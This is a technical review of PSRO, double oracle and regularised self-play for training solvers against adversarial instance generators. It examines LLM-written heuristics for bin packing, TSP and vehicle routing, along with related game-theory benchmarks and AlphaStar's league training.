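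| Problem | Fixed procedure | Function the language model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Online bin packing | Puts each item into the bin with the highest score, among those with room | The score of each bin |
| Travelling salesman | Guided local search: makes small improvements to a trip, and treats overused roads as longer to escape dead ends | How much longer each road becomes |
| Vehicle routing | Builds routes one customer at a time | The choice of the next customer |

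A best response in this game is only the best function of the given kind. A generator is a function that returns problem instances, and the payoff is the solver's average gap from a reference value. ASRO starts with small populations and runs the PSRO loop eight times. In each round, it updates the payoff table, computes the equilibrium mixtures of the restricted game, and adds one new solver and one new generator.

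The search for new programs uses an earlier method, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which keeps a working set of 10 or 20 programs, each with a short description of its idea. The language model receives some of these programs and one of five instructions: write something very different, build on an idea they share, refine one program, change its numbers, or simplify it. In the travelling salesman experiments, this produces about 100 new candidates per player in each round. The instructions do not include the opponents' code, so opponents affect the search only through the scores.

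Each solver also trains partly on instances from a fixed base generator, which places cities uniformly at random in the two routing problems. This generator supplies at least 40 per cent of the training instances for the travelling salesman problem and 30 per cent for the other two problems. This works like a minimum probability for one policy. In round 2 of the worked run, a 40 per cent share for G1 would lead the solver to learn S3 instead of S2. In the experiments, a very small share could make training unstable, while a very large one reduced the benefit of the learned generators. Because the solver no longer responds to the exact equilibrium, double oracle's convergence proof does not apply.

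The payoffs are noisy because ASRO uses only two to five instances from each generator, depending on the problem. All solvers receive the same instances, which makes comparisons more reliable. But when a search picks the best of 100 candidates on so few instances, the chosen program may have scored highest by luck.

The paper measures convergence by adding the gain from the newly found solver to the gain from the newly found generator. This approximate NashConv generally fell over the eight rounds, with the largest fluctuations in bin packing. As with the neural solvers, the fall may only mean that the search became less able to find improvements.

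### One attack and the reply to it

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* describes one exchange in bin packing. After four rounds, the equilibrium put most of the generator's probability on a program called g4. The items g4 generates look easy to pack at first but leave gaps too small for later ones.

An invented example shows how such an attack works. Suppose two bins have 42 and 50 units free, and items of size 40, 42 and 10 arrive in that order. Best Fit, a standard rule that places each item in the bin where it leaves the least room, puts the 40-unit item into the 42-unit space and wastes 2 units. The 42-unit item then goes into the other bin and leaves 8 units, so the 10-unit item needs a new bin. If the 40-unit item had gone into the 50-unit space, the other two would have filled the remaining spaces exactly.

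The search answered g4 with a solver called s5, which accepts a looser fit now to keep space usable later. The final population contains a rule of this general kind that is short enough to analyse by hand. In the simplified form that the paper prints, the score of a bin is

score = e^(−(b − w)/w) − (1 + 2f)·|w/b − t|^1.5

Here w is the item's size, b is the bin's free space, and f measures how full the bins are overall, from 0 to 1. The target t rises from about 0.10 to 0.35 as the bins fill. The first term rewards a tight fit, and the second penalises bins where the item's share of the free space would be far from t.

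When the bins are almost empty, an exact fit scores 0.15 and a bin with twice the necessary space scores 0.12. When the bins are half full, these scores are −0.36 and 0.08, so the rule avoids the exact fit. This is a mistake because taking an exact fit never increases the number of bins needed. Any later items that would have gone into the gap can go where the current item would otherwise have gone. A generator could exploit this flaw by sending items that exactly fill the gaps. Nobody could find such a flaw by looking at a neural network's weights.

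### Results on public test sets

The main comparison is with EoH, which uses the same program search but trains only on the base generator. The table shows some of the average gaps, in per cent. Hard28 is a set of difficult bin-packing problems, and CVRPLib is a public collection of vehicle routing problems.

| Test set | Fixed training distribution | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, training distribution | 1.56 | 1.20 |
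| Hard28, random order | 8.40 | 8.06 |
| Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02 | 12.45 |
| TSPLib, up to 200 cities | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| TSPLib, 201 to 500 cities | 1.99 | 0.49 |
| TSPLib, 501 to 1,000 cities | 3.40 | 1.43 |
| TSPLib, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| CVRPLib, set A | 20.19 | 16.85 |
| CVRPLib, set F | 59.78 | 28.71 |
| CVRPLib, set X | 25.71 | 13.65 |

The largest improvement, on Hard28 with the smallest items first, arises because all solvers that open a new bin only when an item fits in none of the old ones produce the same packing. Once an item doesn't fit in the old bins, no later item will, since later items are at least as large. Best Fit, First Fit (which uses the first bin with enough room) and the EoH solver therefore all have a gap of exactly 40.02 per cent. For example, with bins of capacity 10 and items of 2, 3, 7 and 8, they all use three bins, although 2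 + 8 and 3 + 7 would fit into two.

To do better, ASRO's solver must sometimes open a new bin while an old one still has room. It may have learned this from its opponents, since one generator in the final population sorts its items by size and then partly shuffles them. This ability matters less when items arrive in random order, and the gap fell by only 0.34 points in that case.

On TSPLib, ASRO's relative advantage is smaller on the largest maps. It reduces the gap by 75 per cent on maps with 201 to 500 cities, but by only 29 per cent on those with more than 1,000. On the five largest maps, the two methods have the same gaps to three decimal places. Perhaps time ran out before the learned function could change the trip, and the fixed procedure produced both results.

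The TSPLib results also test a single solver rather than a mixture. The paper lists the gap of one "final ASRO solver" on each map, and the average gap for maps with more than 1,000 cities is 3.00 per cent, which matches the table. As with the neural solvers, the improvement comes from training against varied opponents, not from drawing a policy at random.

In vehicle routing, the gap fell by about half on the irregular sets E, F, M and X, and by 14 to 18 per cent on sets A, B and P. Training for the worst case should help more on irregular sets, as it did here. The improved solver is still weak because it builds each route one customer at a time and never revises it.

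### What the ablations separate

Unlike EoH, ASRO trains its solvers on more varied instances, adapts these instances to the solvers, and keeps both players' old programs. Two further experiments on the travelling salesman problem separate the effects of some of these differences.

The first trains EoH on a fixed mixture of five kinds of map: 30 per cent uniform, 25 per cent clustered, and 15 per cent each of grids, rings and uniform maps with a dense corner. The second is self-play, in which each player keeps only its newest program and trains against the opponent's newest one. The table shows average gaps as percentages. The last row comes from a separate test in which ASRO had 2,200 seconds.

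| Training | Up to 200 cities | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 | Uniform maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform maps only | 0.77 | 1.99 | 3.40 | 4.20 | 0.27 |
| Five fixed kinds of map | 0.44 | 1.17 | 2.03 | 3.66 | 0.28 |
| Self-play | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| ASRO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 2.82 | 0.06 |
| ASRO, 2,200 seconds | 0.32 | 0.94 | 2.42 | 3.99 | 0.12 |

Both simpler methods improved considerably on uniform training. On TSPLib maps with up to 1,000 cities, varied fixed maps achieved 61 to 82 per cent of ASRO's improvement, and self-play achieved 70 to 87 per cent. On larger maps, varied fixed maps achieved 39 per cent and self-play 51 per cent.

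ASRO had the lowest gap in every column of the ablation table, but the margin is uncertain. The table gives no error ranges, and ASRO's results in it differ from those in the main comparison by up to 0.30 points, which is as large as its advantage over varied fixed maps with 501 to 1,000 cities.

EoH trained only on uniform maps, yet ASRO's solver had a much smaller gap on them. A best response to uniform maps would do at least as well on them as any other solver, so EoH's search had not found one. Part of ASRO's advantage must therefore come from a more effective search rather than from protection against unfamiliar maps.

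The comparison with self-play is the closest test of keeping a population, but ASRO both stores old programs and weights them by an equilibrium. Giving all stored generators equal weight would show whether the equilibrium matters. ASRO can also score candidates on more maps, which makes it less likely that a program wins by luck. By the last round, it can test a candidate solver on three maps from each of about eight generators, while self-play has only one learned generator to draw from. Self-play also keeps some information from earlier rounds if its search, like ASRO's, begins each round with the previous round's working set.

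ASRO also evidently had more computing time than EoH in the main comparison. When each method had 2,200 seconds, EoH's results matched its main results, while ASRO's were worse than its own. ASRO still beat uniform training everywhere in this equal-time test, but by only 0.21 points on the largest maps. The paper does not report an equal-time test against self-play or varied fixed maps. Both had lower gaps than the time-limited ASRO on maps with more than 500 cities, so either might match the full method given equal time.

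ASRO's results also depend on the language model and search method used as its oracle. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2. On maps with 501 to 1,000 cities, the gap was 0.96 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash and 3.00 per cent with the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B, a larger difference than that between ASRO and EoH. ASRO's advantage became much smaller when EoH's search was replaced with ReEvo, in which the language model also writes comments on earlier attempts. Compared with ReEvo on a fixed distribution, ASRO reduced the gap by 21 per cent on the smallest TSPLib maps but by only 3 per cent on the largest. The paper concludes that the gains do not depend on a particular search method, although the size of the gains clearly varies with the method used.

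### ACEvo: an arms race without an archive

*ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method, originally called EALG. It keeps ten solvers and ten generators and runs for 20 rounds. In each round, it finds the generator that causes the largest gaps and has the language model rewrite every solver to do better on that generator's instances. It then selects ten good, varied solvers from the old and new ones, and updates the generators in the same way. The language model also compares each program with its new version and writes advice for later rounds.

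The method keeps ten solvers, discards any program that drops out of the ten, and does not compute an equilibrium mixture. Training against the hardest current generator resembles iterated best response, which cycled between S1 and S2 in the three-by-three game. Keeping ten varied solvers may prevent such a cycle, but Duan and colleagues do not test this.

On hard 400-city maps from ACEvo's own generator, its solver had a gap of 5.5 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for the best competing method. With 1,000 cities, the gaps were 7.7 and 7.8 per cent. These tests resemble exploitability in a restricted game, because ACEvo trained against the generator that made the maps. Duan and colleagues report that ACEvo consistently has the lowest gap on TSPLib maps with up to 2,000 cities, but their table shows another method ahead on seven of these maps.

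On the 14 TSPLib maps with more than 1,000 cities that appear in both papers, ACEvo has an average gap of 1.43 per cent and ASRO 2.73 per cent. ReEvo, which had no adversary, also had a smaller gap than ASRO, averaging 1.75 per cent on the same maps in ACEvo's experiments. ACEvo and ReEvo use a function that calculates penalties from the table of distances, whereas ASRO's function repeatedly updates the distances during the search. Such differences may matter more on large maps than how a method stores its opponents, so these results do not show that an archive is unnecessary.

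### MOSAIC: instances that separate two solvers

A hard instance is not always useful for training. If every solver does equally badly on it, it does not help to choose between them. Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, therefore look for instances on which one solver does much better than another. For solvers h₁ and h₂ and an instance x, they use the ratio

m(x) = cost of h₁'s solution / cost of h₂'s solution

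The method first searches for instances with a high ratio, which favour h₂, and then for instances with a low ratio, which favour h₁. In the three-by-three game, S1's trips are 1.09/1.03 = 1.06 times as long as S2's on G2, and 1.01/1.07 = 0.94 times as long on G1. These two generators separate S1 from S2 most clearly.

MOSAIC stores its results in a grid whose axes are measurable features of an instance. For travelling salesman maps, one axis is the fraction of distances between cities that are distinct. The other is the number of groups of cities that can all reach one another through links from each city to its three nearest neighbours. Each cell holds up to three instances, the solver that does best on them, and the language model's notes on what works there. A new solver has to beat the current one in only some cells, so a specialist can stay in the grid even if its average performance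 is poor.

If the search finds no instance on which h₂ beats h₁, the method gives all of h₂'s cells to h₁ without testing h₁ there. The method has the same weakness as a learned exploiter, because a failed search does not prove that no such instance exists.

After training, MOSAIC selects a small portfolio of solvers that complement each other on validation instances. It then runs all of them on each new instance and keeps the best solution. MOSAIC uses the features to guide training, but not to choose the solver at this stage. The table shows average gaps in per cent on uniform, grid, ring and mixed maps, with GPT-5-nano as the language model. EoH-S evolves a complementary set of solvers on fixed training maps.

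| Solvers run on each map | 50 cities | 100 cities | 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoH-S, best of five | 5.51 | 10.33 | 14.05 |
| MOSAIC, best of three | 6.01 | 9.06 | 12.18 |
| MOSAIC, best of five | 5.03 | 7.93 | 10.96 |
| MOSAIC, best of all stored solvers | 3.15 | 5.74 | 8.81 |

These gaps are much larger than ASRO's because the solvers build a trip one city at a time and do not improve it afterwards. All training began with uniform maps of 50 cities, so the advantage on maps of 200 cities is evidence of generalisation to larger ones.

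In an ablation with GPT-4o-mini, keeping the stored instances fixed raised the average gap from 9.57 to 10.24 per cent, and replacing the grid with an ordinary population of 20 solvers raised it to 13.12 per cent. Preserving specialists may matter more than finding new instances, but removing the grid also removed the local tests and notes that guide the search. Gungordu and colleagues found that the ordinary population came to contain near-duplicates, so running more of its solvers on each map hardly helped.

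### Choosing a solver after seeing the instance

A portfolio can do better than any mixture of the same solvers. Let g(i, x) be the gap of solver i on instance x, and let p_i be its probability in a mixture. Since a weighted average cannot be below its smallest member,

min over i of g(i, x) ≤ sum over i of p_i·g(i, x)

This holds for every instance, and so for the average over any distribution of instances. The difference can be large even if the payoff table shows none. Suppose one solver has a gap of zero on half of a generator's maps and 10 per cent on the other half, and a second solver has the reverse. Both solvers average 5 per cent, and so does every mixture of them, but choosing the better solver for each map gives a gap of zero.

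The advantage comes from the order of moves. A mixture protects a player who has to choose without knowing the generator's move. In the three-by-three game, a player who knows the generator's move before choosing has a worst case of 3 per cent instead of 4.83 per cent.

If they have time, route planners can use this advantage by running several solvers on the same map and keeping the best trip. Online bin packing does not allow this, because the solver must place each item before seeing later ones and cannot move it afterwards. Mixing is still useful there, because the generator must commit to a sequence of items without knowing which solver the player has drawn.

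A program could predict the best solver from an instance's features instead of running every solver. If it picks the best solver in the three-by-three game with probability a, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, its average gaps on G1, G2 and G3 are 5.5 − 4.5a, 6.5 − 3.5a and 9 − 7a per cent. All three are below the mixture's 4.83 per cent if a is above about 0.6, so the program would not have to be right every time.

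But a selector can itself be exploitable. If a generator could make G1 maps with the features of G3 maps, the selector would run S2 on them, and the gap would be 7 per cent, which is worse than the mixture's guarantee.

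## Comparison with simpler training methods

PSRO keeps old opponents so that training does not cycle through the same strategies, but it has to solve a new learning problem in every round and fill in a growing payoff table. Regularised self-play addresses the same problem with less computation. It trains a single network against itself, limits how far each update can move the policy, and penalises policies that become too predictable. When Rudolph and colleagues compared the two approaches, regularised self-play had much lower exploitability, although they tested only the original form of PSRO.

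### Seven algorithms in five games

Rudolph and colleagues set out to test general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to better results. Their hypothesis was that these methods, if well tuned, do at least as well as learned versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR, the standard exact method for poker, minimises regret separately in each information state. They tested seven algorithms:

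- three general policy-gradient methods in self-play: PPO (proximal policy optimisation), PPG (phasic policy gradient) and MMD (magnetic mirror descent)
- R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics), a more specialised policy-gradient method
- neural fictitious self-play
- PSRO
- ESCHER, a learned version of CFR

Rudolph and colleagues tested each algorithm with 50 settings in each of five games, with three runs of 10 million steps per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new random seeds, to guard against settings that had looked good by luck. This added 1,750 runs. The whole experiment took more than 345,000 CPU hours.

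The three general policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability, at roughly equal levels. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in most. Direct matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

The paper shows most results as plots, but it gives numbers for PSRO in the four board games. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, so an exploitability of 1 means a best response wins every game from either seat. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The last two columns show exact methods after 512 rounds.

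| Game with hidden pieces | Value for the first mover | PSRO, 10th percentile of settings | PSRO, median setting | Exact fictitious play | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 Hex | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| 3×3 Hex, abrupt | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.193 | 0.0010 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

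PSRO ended close to the worst possible score with half of its settings. Rudolph and colleagues measured their MMD program's approximate exploitability at about 0.14 in tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Hex. Approximate figures can understate exploitability, but the difference from PSRO is large.

### How regularisation stops the cycling

MMD shows the mechanism most clearly. At each step, the new policy π maximises

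E[q(a)] − α·KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_old)

Here q(a) is the value of action a against the current opponent, and KL again measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference policy ρ, called the magnet, which is often uniform. The third keeps the new policy close to the old one. For a single decision, the solution is

π(a) ∝ [π_old(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η·q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

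When α is zero, the update is the multiplicative weights rule, whose average mixture converges in zero-sum games, though its latest mixture may not. When α is positive, each update also pulls the policy toward the magnet.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players use the same mixture, which is close to one third each, and the magnet is uniform. Each update then multiplies the distance from equilibrium by approximately

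√(1 + η²/3) / (1 + αη)

With η at 0.3 and α at 0, the mixture spirals outwards and its distance from equilibrium doubles about every 47 updates. With α at 0.2, the mixture still circles the equilibrium, but its distance halves about every 16 updates, so the latest network can be used without averaging it with earlier ones.

PPO and PPG also limit the size of updates, though in other ways, and their entropy bonus, a reward for randomness, acts much like a uniform magnet. The best average results came with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven widely used libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. This may explain why PPO had looked weak in earlier comparisons, since researchers who used the defaults would have tested self-play with very little damping.

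A constant pull also biases the policy. With a uniform magnet, the policy settles where each action's probability is proportional to e^(q(a)/α). If α is 0.2, an action worth 1 less than the best one is still played 0.7 per cent as often. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that exploitability therefore stays above zero in MMD. Reducing α over time removes this bias. R-NaD instead replaces the reference policy with the current policy at intervals, which provably leads to a Nash equilibrium.

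The bias gets worse when there are many bad actions. If 1,000 actions are each worth 1 less than the best, the same formula gives them a combined 87 per cent of the probability. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, studied this problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players have to walk across a grid to make their move, and most walks forfeit the game. PPO made no progress for about 7 million steps with a uniform magnet whose pull weakened steadily, but it converged within 2 million steps with a magnet that followed a moving average of the network's own parameters. They compared only versions of PPO, so their results are not direct evidence about PSRO.

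### Whether PSRO had a fair test

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, they tested none of PSRO's many later variants, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps.

The budget is a particular problem for PSRO because each round has to train new best responses. In the main experiment, each one trained for 125 to 8,000 games. Rudolph and colleagues also tried 2,500 to 160,000 games, but the results were worse, with the 10th percentile of exploitability rising from 0.72–0.80 to 0.88–0.97. Longer training leaves time for fewer rounds. A game of tic-tac-toe has at least five moves, so if every move counts as a step, training two policies for 160,000 games each takes at least 1.6 million steps, and the budget allows at most six rounds. A larger budget might help PSRO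 more than the other methods, but neither short nor long training made it competitive at this one.

The comparison also varied the type of policy along with the training method. PSRO learned its best responses with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and plays the one with the highest estimate, whereas the self-play methods learned policies that randomise. Part of PSRO's disadvantage may therefore come from using deterministic policies, since it has to mix many of them when the equilibrium is complicated.

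PSRO did best in ordinary 3×3 Hex with hidden pieces, where one policy is enough because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. Several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium in this game with some random seeds. The other three board games require mixing. They involve no chance, so two deterministic policies always produce a win, a loss or a draw, with a payoff of 1, −1 or 0, and values such as 0.38 and 0.67 are possible only with randomisation.

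Exact fictitious play follows the same pattern. It solved ordinary Hex, but in the other three games its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 after 512 best responses per player. These responses were exact, so learning errors cannot explain the slow progress. Double oracle might need fewer rounds than fictitious play because it chooses its mixture from the payoffs, but the paper does not test an exact version of it.

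### Comparisons published in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-game experiment with newer variants of PSRO. In the closest test, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) compared regularised self-play with PSRO in games where players choose from a continuous range of bets or resources. Both methods used policy gradients, since PSRO trained its best responses with PPO. The self-play network represented each choice as a mixture of a few bell curves.

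In two small poker games and two versions of Blotto, self-play reached strong strategies much sooner than PSRO. According to the abstract, it matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. But according to the results section, PSRO got closer to equilibrium with more training, because each round added a bell curve to its mixture while the self-play network had only four. The better method therefore depends on the amount of training and on how many actions the equilibrium mixes. Except in Kuhn poker, the exploitability figures are estimates made with learned opponents. Some of the Blotto estimates were negative, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence.

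The same self-play method also learned full no-limit Texas hold'em in four days, and the resulting agent played about evenly with Slumbot. Local best response, limited to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds, lost 1.623 big blinds per hand to this agent, but had beaten the original Slumbot heavily under the same limit. This is encouraging but does not rule out other weaknesses.

Researchers have tested the newer PSRO variants mainly against each other and in smaller games. Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO with other population methods, and Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki did the same for Virtual Double Oracle. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to find a new rule for choosing the training mixture. With exact best responses, the rule was among the best after 100 rounds, but the paper compared it with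 other rules for PSRO. None of these tests shows how a newer variant would compare with well-tuned PPO. Two rounds of Global PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel would use almost all of the budget that Rudolph and colleagues allowed, so the method would need a larger one.

Self-play has produced superhuman programs in large games with hidden information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, combined self-play with search during play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In an earlier account with the same title, Straka and Schmid explain that they dropped population-based training because a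 simpler method was enough. But matches against humans and rankings do not measure exploitability, as KataGo's defeats by trained adversaries showed.

### Sharing training data between players

Ordinary PSRO trains each player's best response in separate games, so the second player learns nothing while the first learns against the second player's mixture. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, avoid this waste by recording games between the players' current mixtures and training both best responses on the same games.

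In the poker experiments, PSRO ran for 100 rounds with 10,000 training games per best response. Two players therefore needed 2 million games with separate training and 1 million with shared data. The saving would be larger with more players, because all of them could train on the same record of each game.

The difficulty is that the record contains only situations that the current mixtures reach. If neither player ever makes a large bet, the data cannot show whether a large bet would win. This hardly mattered in Kuhn poker, where the games covered every situation. In Leduc poker, NashConv stopped falling early and remained well above that of ordinary PSRO. Bighashdel and colleagues tried four remedies:

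| Version | What changes | Result in Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | The new policy copies the current mixture wherever data are scarce | Better, but still far from PSRO |
| Random exploration | Players choose a random action 10% of the time | Moderate improvement |
| Targeted exploration | Players follow the response still in training 50% of the time | Close to PSRO with half the training games |
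| Hybrid | Targeted exploration, with separate training every tenth round | About equal to PSRO |

The hybrid needs about 1.1 million training games, because ten of the 100 rounds use twice as many as the others. It keeps most of the reduction in games without the loss of accuracy.

Exploration also changes the opponent that each player learns to beat. If players explore with probability δ, payoffs span a range R and each response is within ε of the best, Bighashdel and colleagues state that no player can gain more than

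ε + 2Rδ

by switching strategy when the run ends. With targeted exploration at its best setting, δ is 0.5 and the bound is ε + R. This guarantees nothing, since no player can ever gain more than R. The proof also counts exploration only once per game, although players can explore at every decision. If each player makes up to m decisions, δ should be replaced by 1 − (1 − δ)^m. With three decisions and a δ of 0.1, this is 0.27. The case for targeted exploration is therefore empirical.

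In three games with continuous movement, targeted exploration did about as well as ordinary PSRO, and both beat DDPG and MADDPG, two standard methods that do not use a population. This does not contradict Rudolph and colleagues, because DDPG and MADDPG learn deterministic policies and lack the regularisation that made self-play work.

### The cost of the payoff table

Shared data reduce the work of training policies but not of filling the payoff table. After 100 rounds, each player has 101 policies and the table has 10,201 entries. At 1,000 games per entry, the default in the PSRO program that Rudolph and colleagues used, filling it takes about 10 million games, five times the 2 million training games in the poker experiment.

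*Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that game simulation was the main bottleneck in PSRO's running time, and proposed a version that needs no simulation and keeps only a limited window of policies. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) instead simulated at most 5 per cent of the payoffs each time the payoff table was built. After twelve rounds in an artificial game, exploitability was 0.024 with the paper's estimator and 0.113 with the uniform method.

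Some users want the payoff table itself, which shows which policies beat which. A security team may find a list of attacks and the defences that fail against them more useful than a single strong defence. Route planners may also want several solvers to run on each map. These are good reasons to have a population, but developers can build one without PSRO by saving copies of a self-play network during training, then fill in the payoff table afterwards. PSRO's policies may be more varied, because it trains each one to beat a different mixture, but exploitability comparisons do not test this.

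### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is the best-known large-scale use of agents trained to exploit each other. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a league, where agents regularly add frozen copies of themselves as opponents for the others. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes who trains against whom:

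| Agents | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Themselves and all past players | To play well against everyone |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | To find weaknesses shared by the whole league |

Each of the game's three races, or playable factions, had one main agent. After adding a copy of itself to the league, an exploiter could return to its starting point, an agent trained to imitate human games, and look for a different weakness. A narrow strategy that beat a main agent was enough to make that agent improve, so exploiters did not have to be strong in general. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 specialised processors for 44 days, and the league produced almost 900 players.

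The league is related to PSRO but follows a different procedure. Its agents kept learning while their opponents changed, and Rudolph and colleagues group it with methods based on fictitious play. Its success is therefore better evidence for using exploiters and old opponents in training than for training against a restricted equilibrium.

Vinyals and colleagues measured AlphaStar's strength in online games against people. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players. These results measure average performance against human opponents, not exploitability, and the exploiters' wins give only a lower bound on exploitability. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals and reports that they were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, so the original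 league had probably missed some weaknesses.

The ranking also doesn't show how much the league contributed, because training also used human data and a very large amount of computation. A direct test would be to run regularised self-play from the same starting agent with the same computing budget, then train new exploiters against both final agents.

### Regularised training for solvers and generators

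Route planning has no comparable benchmark. Researchers have compared solvers trained with PSRO to solvers trained on fixed distributions, and ASRO's ablations included self-play without a population. But apparently nobody has tested well-tuned regularised self-play between a solver and a generator.

The mechanism should carry over, because it requires only a zero-sum game. In a version of the three-by-three example, each player is a single policy that chooses at random among its three options, the magnet is uniform and α is 1 percentage point. The two policies are in balance when the solver plays S1, S2 and S3 with probabilities of about 28, 59 and 13 per cent. Its worst-case gap is 4.92 per cent, compared with 4.83 at the exact equilibrium and 7 for the best single solver. The magnet also keeps S3 in use from the start, whereas alternating best responses never reach it.

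A magnet could also stop the generator from collapsing to one map. If U is the uniform distribution of maps and g(I) is the solver's gap on map I, the regularised best response gives each map a probability proportional to

U(I)·e^(g(I)/α)

With α at 5 percentage points, a map with a gap of 12 per cent appears about 7.4 times as often as a map with a gap of 2 per cent, if both are equally likely under the reference distribution. But regular grids would still be rare, because uniform placement almost never produces them. The magnet makes training more stable by weakening the search for the worst case, so the user would have to choose a reference distribution that includes every important kind of map.

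The ranking of the algorithms is less likely to carry over to route planning. In the board games, hidden moves force players to randomise, and PSRO did badly where the equilibrium needed mixing. A route planner sees the map before it acts, so one good network may be enough, as the dominant solvers in the 2021 experiments suggest. The task is therefore more like ordinary Hex, where PSRO sometimes succeeded, but there is also less reason to keep a population of solvers. A population of generators may be more useful, because it prevents the solver from forgetting earlier kinds of map.

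A small benchmark could compare the exact worst cases of PSRO and regularised self-play after training on the same number of maps. There are 480,700 ways to place seven cities on different points of a five-by-five grid, and a computer can find the shortest trip for each. Researchers could then calculate each solver's average gap on every map and take the largest as its worst case.
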